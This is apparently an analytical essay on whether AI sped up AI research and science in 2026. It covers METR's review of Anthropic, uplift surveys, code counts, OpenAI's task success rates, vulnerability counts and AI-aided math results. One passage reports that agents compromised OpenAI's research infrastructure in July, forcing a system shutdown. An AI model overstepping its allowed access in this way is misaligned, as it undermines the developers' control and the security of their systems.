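These scores can also be described by a one-time jump and a steeper slope, instead of two straight lines. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview. The jump alone didn't fit, because later models' scores kept rising faster than the old trend, but it fitted quite well when followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. When dprkay delayed the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio was 1.69.

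A jump can look like a steeper trend. Suppose Anthropic's models improve at 15 points a year for five months, jump by 8 points, and then improve at 25 points a year for seven months. They gain about 29 points in total, the same as in a year of steady progress at nearly twice the old rate. But if no further jump occurs, they gain only 25 points the following year.

Both descriptions imply that progress is faster than before October 2025, but they differ on how much of the year's gain is likely to be repeated. Dprkay guesses that progress is now about twice as fast as before, but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. If so, the slope has risen more than once, and the corresponding growth in task length has been superexponential. The scores are too noisy to establish this, and dprkay thinks the whole pattern could be noise.

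### Computing power and AI's contribution

Other than AI assistance, the obvious possible explanation for the speed-up is more computing power. If capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, steady exponential growth in computing produces a straight line on the AECI, so computing would have to grow at a faster rate to produce a speed-up. Suppose that tripling computing power every year accounts for 15 points a year. To reach 29 points a year with computing alone, Anthropic would have to increase it more than eightfold each year.

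METR looked at Anthropic's training compute in many areas and was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration. The public can't check this because the figures are confidential. The conclusion seems to concern the growth rate of training compute, so it may still be compatible with an unusually large training run for Mythos Preview, as dprkay notes.

Ruling out faster growth in training compute still leaves other explanations, such as hiring. According to dprkay, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, one as the largest factor and the other as one of the two largest. The public version gives another researcher's preferred explanation only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

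METR nevertheless guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though this is a very uncertain judgment. Its published reasons are that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration and that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI's contribution has grown since. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the added speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level.

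Most of that help comes from AI assisting human researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous AI research contributed less, though METR saw some signs that it would soon matter more.

### Why individual uplift is larger than the gain in progress

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI raises a person's or team's output. Doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily make a company's models improve twice as fast. Researchers still have to wait for computing power to run experiments, and AI may help less with meetings, planning and deciding which results to trust than it does with programming.

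Even a claim about individual uplift can be much stronger than it sounds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one interpretation of a fourfold gain, in which Anthropic would value AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. Redwood's Greenblatt thinks a gain of that size is very unlikely. He estimated the real figure at about 1.6x in spring 2026.

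Todd calculates that a labor productivity gain of 1.6 times would speed up AI progress by only about 1.2 times. A simple formula helps to compare this with other estimates:

$$P = u^{a}$$

Here $u$ is the uplift, $P$ is the resulting speed of progress compared with no uplift, and $a$ measures how strongly progress depends on researchers' output when computing stays the same. Todd's figures imply that $a$ is about 0.39, since $1.6^{0.39}$ is about 1.2.

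Other people have made similar estimates. Greenblatt thought a fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. A July note from METR (2026) guesses that progress would double at an uplift of about 3.5. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift its staff had reported, or about 40. Applying the same formula to each gives:

| Source of the estimate | Implied $a$ | Speed of progress at 4× uplift | Speed of progress at 12× uplift | Uplift needed to double progress |
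|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.19 | 1.3× | 1.6× | 40× |
| Todd | 0.39 | 1.7× | 2.6× | 6× |
| Greenblatt | 0.40 | 1.75× | 2.7× | 5.6× |
| METR | 0.55 | 2.2× | 4.0× | 3.5× |

The formula is a simplification, and progress might come to depend more or less on researchers' output as uplift grows. But it shows that people could agree on the uplift and still disagree about whether progress had doubled.

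For AI to make progress 1.8 times as fast, as METR concluded in November, uplift would have to be about 3 by the July note's estimate, 4.5 by Todd's or 23 by Anthropic's. An uplift of 23 is hard to believe, since even Anthropic's staff reported only about half that in October. So if METR is right, progress probably depends more on researchers' output than Anthropic assumed in April.

### Staff surveys

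Anthropic's staff have reported rapidly rising uplift from its models. The median was 2 for Opus 4.6 in February, and the average was about 4 for Mythos Preview in April. By October, users of the most capable internal model reported about 12, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

These numbers are much less reliable than they look. The April figure came from an informal Slack poll that 130 employees chose to answer. They picked from fixed options, and the question gave 1.25 as an example, which may have influenced their answers. Many had also moved to different kinds of work as the models improved, so they had to compare their current output with what they imagined they could have done without AI.

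In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Infobae reports that in its November assessment, METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't equal acceleration across a company.

Reported gains also depend on whether they are measured in speed or value. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported to METR were in the value of their work. In the same survey, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast (METR, 2026). Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for extra work they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. If an engineer uses AI to make ten charts instead of one, the other nine may be of little use. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as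 valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. That is a much slower rise than Anthropic's staff reported.

Reported uplift rose sixfold between February and October. That increase would be accurate even if every figure were too high, as long as people always exaggerated by the same factor. But the polls used different groups and questions, and staff who hear every few weeks that the models have improved may exaggerate more over time. AI has probably become more useful at Anthropic, judging by the surveys, but they can't show whether it has doubled the pace of progress.

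### Counts of code

The amount of code engineers produce can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer merged, or added to the company's shared software, was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

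In a July note, METR concluded that if a line of code were still worth as much as before, the eightfold increase in code would mean coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity. The gain is well below eightfold because code is only one part of research. In a simple model where code contributes one-third of a researcher's output, eight times as much code raises that output by a factor of $8^{1/3}$, or 2. If AI needs twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, the effective increase in code is only fourfold, and the gain falls to a factor of about 1.6.

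Much of the new code may also be worth little. METR suggests that AI may greatly speed up low-stakes programming that people would never have done without it, and that such code may be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Suppose AI adds seven lines, each worth 10% as much as a normal line, for every line an engineer would have written anyway. There would be eight times as much code, but it would be worth only 1.7 times as much in total. Researchers may also write some unnecessary code because they enjoy working with AI.

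The code count is consistent with either a large uplift or a fairly modest one. Anthropic could narrow the range by reporting how much of the new code people use and how often it contributes to a better model.

### Objections to METR's conclusion

Anthropic's faster improvement may be partly a recovery from a slow period. METR acknowledges that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would raise the ratio of its recent rate to its earlier one. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers gives this some support. With the same recent rate, an earlier rate only 36% higher would lower Anthropic's ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. But even 1.4 is an acceleration, and catching up can't explain for long why a company at or near the front keeps improving faster.

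METR studied only one company, so its assessment can't show that the whole field has doubled its pace. Anthropic may have benefited from ideas its competitors already knew, or from AI tools they didn't have.

Like the public ECI, the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results a computer can check. METR says this could make the acceleration look larger than it is. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so this objection matters mainly when people apply the estimate to AI progress in general. But METR also found signs that the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Separately, Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released data on its internal use of AI as detailed as OpenAI's.

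A more serious problem is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, though METR could say that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, especially since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

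Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods but a weaker one for withholding every result, since some results could perhaps be published as broad ranges without revealing how Anthropic achieved them.

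METR's conclusion still carries some weight because the team changed its mind after seeing the evidence. It had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, since diminishing returns and the need for more computing should make one difficult. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the redacted case is stronger than the public one. Outsiders can't tell whether it is, and METR's staff disagreed about how to combine the evidence.

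In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

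The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a sign of dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. McCandlish wrote in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress, and of where it stood against the safety policy, within weeks.

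## AI performance on real research work inside companies

METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast covers well-specified tasks that are easy to grade. But much of the work at an AI company involves vague requests, poorly documented software and experiments that fail for unclear reasons. In 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how often AI agents succeed at this everyday work.

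### OpenAI's task data

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimates that the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These figures come from whatever tasks researchers gave agents, rather than from a benchmark. In September, OpenAI explained how it had analyzed such requests from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would have needed. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its chart of success rates omitted any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI then updated the method for November. The two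 sets of results may therefore not be directly comparable.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes much of the most open-ended work. If a researcher asks an agent for a new research idea, nobody may know for months whether it was good. Agents also often needed help to succeed. In the September data, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

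The November success rates vary widely between kinds of task:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the figures for technical questions and environments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* covers broader categories of work between August and October, with success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

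An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if its mistakes are easy to spot. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model plus help from a mid-career engineer. By October, each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, 11 times as much as in May.

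OpenAI's models haven't improved anywhere near 11 times as fast. TechRadar reports that they have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the industry. The two versions use different benchmarks, so even that small difference may not be real. But most of the growth in agent use came near the end of the period, and any effect on new models may take months to appear.

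### What two measurements can show

OpenAI's headline comparison gives two points for each group of tasks, which is too few to determine the shape of growth. The table shows three curves that fit the rise from 23% to 46%. In the last, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grow by a constant factor.

| What stays constant | Halfway between March and October | October 2026 | May 2027 |
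|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained per month | 34.5% | 46% | 69% |
| Percentage growth in the success rate | 32.5% | 46% | 92% |
| Percentage growth in the odds of success | 33.5% | 46% | 71% |

The figures are good evidence of improvement but can't show whether it sped up. To show that, a third measurement halfway through the period would have to distinguish values one percentage point apart. With 50 sessions, the smallest number OpenAI allowed in its September chart, random variation alone gives a margin of error of about 13 points either way. OpenAI probably had many more sessions for common tasks, but classifier errors would remain.

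METR's formula for time horizons makes it possible to compare these success rates with its graph. Suppose the typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, the midpoints on a log scale. Fitting METR's curve through the two success rates for each month gives:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
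| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. They differ because the odds of success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. A flatter curve reaches 80% only for much shorter tasks.

The 80% horizon estimate is very fragile because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it. If October's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had been 49% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 31 minutes, nearly twice as long, while the 50% horizon would have risen by only about a fifth.

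### Naam's comparison with the graphs

Naam argues that the data from OpenAI and Google contradict both METR's graph and the *AI 2027* scenario. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The time horizons predicted from the models' ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that the original *AI 2027* forecast overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

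He acknowledges that exponential growth can quickly close a gap of this size. If task length doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap delays any given capability by about 20 months. His more important claim is therefore that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* predicted.

Part of the gap in level comes from how people count hours. METR times people who are new to a project, and they can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold and says the gaps are larger than that. But if OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced researcher, correcting for that range would reduce its 33-fold gap to about 2- to 7-fold. OpenAI's September description mentions only the time "a human" would take, so it isn't clear how much of this correction applies.

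The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's updated tests, published in November, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week. If that figure uses METR's usual 50% success rate, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours estimated from OpenAI's data. In that case, differences in familiarity could explain most or even all of the gap.

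In May, some forecasters worried that METR's tasks had become too easy for Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks still left plenty of room to measure progress if the standard were raised to 80% or 95% success.

But a high standard is harder to apply to ordinary work than to a benchmark, because some requests fail whatever the model's ability. For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of ten hours and, on METR's typical curve, an 80% horizon of two hours. If 15% of requests fail regardless of their length, because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken, the measured 50% horizon falls to 6.6 hours, but the 80% horizon falls to 24 minutes.

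Naam raised his figure for OpenAI to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and says the uncertainty does not much change his overall conclusions. But his result depends on estimating the share of such failures correctly. If that share varies from month to month, it can also hide growth in the 80% horizon.

Four months is a short period for judging growth. Faisal reports that task length in METR's latest tests doubled every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would have grown about 2.2-fold between June and October. In the earlier calculation, changing one success rate by three percentage points nearly doubled the 80% horizon. Naam's data could easily be precise enough to rule out the explosive growth in *AI 2027* for those months, but not METR's trend.

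OpenAI's working conditions also changed during this period. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a system used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. Researchers had to reorganize their work, and in August OpenAI restricted where they could run its Astra model. These changes may have affected which tasks researchers delegated and how often agents succeeded, though OpenAI's data don't show by how much.

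Google's data can't show whether progress is speeding up, because Naam had figures for only one period. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, supports his view that automation has had limited effects so far. It says that AI is automating some components of AI research and development, with people still involved, but finds no significant acceleration of the process as a whole.

Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites one of Naam's charts against a critic who argued that METR's graph, the ECI and the RE-Bench benchmark all point to very short timelines. Naam's data weaken that argument, since they show that an agent with a 16-hour horizon on a benchmark cannot necessarily do two days of a researcher's work reliably. They are much weaker evidence that the underlying trend is slow.

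### How researchers' choices change the results

The success rate of AI models at a company can stay flat while the models improve, because people give better models harder work. Suppose a model succeeds at 70% of tidy three-hour tasks and 20% of messy ones, and researchers give it 60 tidy tasks and 40 messy ones. It completes 50 out of 100. A better model succeeds at 85% of the tidy tasks and 40% of the messy ones, but researchers give it 20 tidy tasks and 80 messy ones, so it completes 49.

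According to OpenAI's September report, researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work to AI. Success rates could therefore understate progress, which would weaken Naam's argument. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because some three-hour tasks have clear instructions and others don't.

Researchers' choice of tasks can also exaggerate progress. As they learn what agents are good at, they may stop delegating tasks that usually fail. In the example, giving the older model 80 tidy tasks instead of 60 would raise its success rate from 50% to 60% without any improvement in the model. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may account for part of the rise since March.

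To separate these effects, OpenAI could save a representative sample of past requests, together with the software and data as they were at the time, and run every new model on it. This fixed test would leave out tasks that nobody had yet thought of delegating, and people would have to judge the results that a computer can't check.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

Even a perfect record of delegated tasks would not explain why AI does so much better on benchmarks than in everyday work. One reason is that benchmark tasks are more clearly defined. Lee notes that in a real workplace, the goal may change partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

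The usual explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best on *verifiable tasks*, whose results a computer can check. An automatic test can score thousands of attempts at a programming problem, but no such test exists for choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America explains that success in such work is ill-defined or slow to confirm, so companies can't generate useful feedback nearly as fast.

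METR's November tests fit this explanation. Kinniment and colleagues found that task length kept growing exponentially, but that AI did poorly on work that depends on judgment. METR's graph and Naam's criticism of how people use it can therefore both be largely right.

OpenAI's results are harder to explain by verifiability. Agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks involving code for running models, even though engineers can fairly easily test whether such code works and how fast it is. They did much better at communication tasks, where quality is harder to define. The tasks may have differed in length, or the classifier may have been more likely to count a passable summary as a success than passable code. Large, unfamiliar software systems are also difficult to work with, even when a final test exists. So verifiability is probably only part of the reason that agents do worse on everyday work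 than on benchmarks.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but object that most attempts to measure progress towards it rely on tasks whose results are easy to check. Their project, CRUX, instead tests whether agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In its first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers leading agents produced.

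Those rejections are strong evidence of a gap, but they can't show that it is growing. Showing that would require testing several generations of models on the same open-ended work and grading how far each paper fell short, because models could improve a great deal before reviewers accepted anything. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

The gap between benchmarks and real work can also grow in hours while staying constant as a ratio. If a model can handle 40-hour tasks on a benchmark and 2-hour tasks in real work, and both lengths double, the difference grows from 38 hours to 76 while the ratio stays at 20. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at similar rates on tidy and messy tasks up to early 2025. If that is still true, the gap is widening in hours but not as a ratio.

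The source of research ideas is another sign of how AI handles open-ended work. Infobae reported that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, and researchers who worked on its initial training described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. These are a few recollections about two models, and it may be hard to say who contributed what in a long conversation. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

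## Discoveries made public since AI began to contribute

If AI is speeding up research generally, not just inside AI companies, discoveries should be appearing in public records more often. Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the apple-picking model, and Nate Rush looked for signs of this in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a METR note from August 2026. They count any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a faster version of an existing algorithm.

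### How the note looks for acceleration

Cunningham and Rush gathered all the dated records they could find, took January 2026 as the month when AI's effects might start to show, and checked whether the trends steepened afterwards. This way they didn't have to decide which discoveries to credit to AI, and they could include work by people who used AI without mentioning it.

However, any other change around January 2026 would look the same. Cunningham and Rush call their observations very loose. They used AI agents to collect and analyze the data, and they expect that their checks missed some mistakes.

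The period after the breakpoint is also too short to show whether rare discoveries have become more frequent. Mathematicians improved the record for multiplying matrices six times between 2010 and 2024, or about once every 28 months. Even if improvements had become three times as frequent in January, the chance of seeing none by August would have been roughly even.

### Software vulnerabilities

The sharpest rise was in reported vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker could exploit. The table includes cURL, a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. The fourth column shows the 2026 figures converted to a yearly rate.

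| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Pace compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The US national database, which covers all kinds of software, had added as many entries by early August as in all of 2025, about 1.7 times the 2025 pace.

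Some of the new flaws are minor, but in cURL the number rated above "low" severity rose from 2 to 14. The AI credits are less informative, since 14 of cURL's 15 list the credited person's employer, an AI security company, rather than a method. At Microsoft and Firefox, such credits cover only a small part of the increase. The rest may come from people who used AI without saying so, or from companies that spent more on conventional searches because they feared what attackers could do with AI.

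The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown much less. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more reported vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that were known to have been exploited. Attackers sometimes take years to use a flaw, so the number exploited may catch up. If it doesn't, the new flaws may be of little use to attackers, or programmers may be fixing them in time.

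A jump in the discovery of flaws can also be temporary, because each program has a limited number of them. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, and people find 5% of them a year. A tool that finds 40% of the remaining flaws each year would find 40 in its first year, then 24, 14 and 9 over the next three years. The higher pace would last only if the tools kept improving or programmers kept adding flaws.

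### Lists of open problems

To measure progress in mathematics, Cunningham and Rush counted solutions to problems on lists that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. They found some acceleration. AI had helped solve three listed problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which is on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century.

Most of the lists are too short to measure a rate. By the note's count, the latest dated solution to one of David Hilbert's 1900 problems came in 1998, and mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A longer list, of 78 problems in computational geometry, showed a slowdown, with 13 of its 17 solutions found by 2010.

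Ben Green's list of 100 open problems is more useful. Mathematicians resolved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the first seven months of 2026, mathematicians and AI models resolved two more and half of a third. Even if the third is counted as fully resolved, the earlier rate would produce three or more in seven months about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence of a speed-up.

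The list of problems posed by Paul Erdős is much longer and shows a clearer rise, but its dates are unreliable. Cunningham and Rush dated each solution by the year of the paper cited for it, although Thomas Bloom, who runs the list's website, warns that its records don't show how quickly people solve problems. The number of solutions also rose in 2024, for which Cunningham and Rush have no good explanation, so AI may not account for all of the later rise, even though it is credited in many of the 2026 solutions.

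### Records for algorithms

Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in algorithms:

| Record | Recent progress | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | One small speed improvement |
| nanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model quickly | Regular records since September 2025, after eight slow months | Five improvements, a small share of the total |
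| CIFAR-10, a similar contest for image recognition | Latest record cut the time by 23%, to about 2 seconds | An AI system set the latest record |
| Gurobi, software for integer programming | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 | None credited |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | From 2.3737 in 2010 to 2.371339 in 2024 | None |

Stockfish provides the best evidence of steady progress. Every development version plays 20,000 games against the same older version on the same hardware, so only software improvements can raise its rating. If the pace had doubled in January, Stockfish would have gained about 30 extra points by August, enough to notice.

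The other records provide less evidence. Gurobi publishes its speed gains once a year, and the series ends in 2025, so it can't yet show any change in 2026. In the nanoGPT contest, progress sped up four months before the chosen breakpoint, and contestants may have used AI without reporting it.

Cunningham and Rush were puzzled by the lack of acceleration. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported new records on all five optimization problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing.

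### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

The note's counts of famous problems were soon out of date. On September 8, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), thousands of AI agents worked on the problem in parallel for 88 hours.

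On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, were fully solved, and special cases were solved in another 27%. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had to withdraw three manuscripts and repair 14 others.

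One of the October results was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how far the number of primes below $x$ can differ from a simple prediction. The important zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and according to the hypothesis it is always exactly 1/2. Before October, nobody had excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width within that range. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

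Six weeks later, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had developed with Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that two groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day. The October result limits the error in the predicted number of primes below $10^{24}$ to roughly $10^{21}$, while the full hypothesis limits it to roughly $10^{12}$.

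AI also made progress that month on a major question in theoretical computer science: how quickly a computer can perform the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI's model found a faster method and a limit on how efficient any circuit for the task can be. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson singled out this limit, along with a similar one for multiplying matrices. The Fourier transform was not on the lists in METR's note, so a count based on those lists would miss this result.

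In October, OpenAI's model also proved that the matrix-multiplication exponent, $\omega$, is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the best possible method takes about $n^{\omega}$ operations, and the method taught in school has an exponent of 3. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, notes that the previous record, 2.371177, had improved on the 1990 bound only in the third decimal place. The October result lowered the bound by about 50 times as much as the six improvements in METR's series from 2010 to 2024 combined.

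On November 24, OpenAI's model proved that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4. A computer has checked this for methods that don't use division, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), which adds that the result won't make computers faster in practice. The fall in the exponent is therefore more like the mathematical results than records like Stockfish's, and it doesn't show that practical algorithms are improving faster.

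These results make four of the note's series out of date. The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier-Stokes problem are both on the Millennium list and Smale's list, and the Riemann hypothesis is also part of Hilbert's eighth problem.

| Series | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Millennium Prize Problems | 1 of 7 solved, none with AI | 3 solved, 2 with AI |
| Smale's problems | 5 of 18 solved, 1 with AI | 7 solved, 3 with AI |
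| Hilbert's problems | No dated solution since 1998 | Riemann hypothesis solved with AI |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | At most 2.371339 | Exactly 2.25 |

The Millennium list was too short to be informative in August, but it now provides strong evidence of acceleration. People solved one of its problems between 2000 and 2025. At that rate, the chance of two or more solutions in the first 11 months of 2026 would have been less than one in a thousand. A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain, but even at one solution every ten years, the chance would have been about one in 250. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the problems in 2000, so nobody could have picked them to make AI look good.

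Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

None of this shows whether mathematics will keep speeding up. Only four Millennium problems remain and the matrix exponent can't fall any further, so these measures of progress run out, much as benchmarks saturate. Hundreds of solutions also carry the date of OpenAI's October release, not the dates its model found them.

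### More papers, but not more results in each

Famous problems are a tiny part of science. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examines ordinary papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, using the site's records for the past 20 years and the full text of about 70,000 papers.

The yearly number of papers on AI had more than quadrupled in recent years. In other fields, growth had picked up only slightly, and only recently. Papers didn't contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Authors who had posted papers before 2020 were appearing on more papers, but with more co-authors on each. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, their output was roughly flat. For example, someone who goes from two papers with two authors each to four papers with four authors each doubles their number of papers, but their share of the credit still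 adds up to one paper.

Brand also tested whether mathematicians were using AI to check their proofs. He had GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs from different years. If authors had run their proofs past an AI model before posting them, the proofs should have contained fewer of the errors that such models can catch, so the mistakes AI models make as reviewers matter less here than usual. The error rate was, if anything, higher in 2025 than in earlier years. Brand suggests that researchers may have been slow to adopt the tools.

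Brand's review of proofs stops in 2025, before most of the advances in METR's note. His analysis is good evidence that AI hadn't transformed ordinary research by then, but it is out of date for mathematics. Cunningham and Rush found that monthly submissions in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, averaged 368 in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. As with the long-run counts of publications, this doesn't prove that discovery sped up, because more papers may not contain more knowledge, especially now that AI can write them.

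### Hypotheses waiting for tests

Scientists say AI saves them time. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. That is about a sixth of a 45-hour week, a useful gain but far from a doubling. These savings are self-reported, and Google sells AI models.

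Nearly half of the scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). This suggests that AI speeds up some stages of research more than others. For example, if a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and AI raises the number it generates from ten to 15, five are added to the backlog every month. The laboratory would generate hypotheses 50% faster without producing tested results any faster, so whether its research has sped up depends on which of the two is measured.

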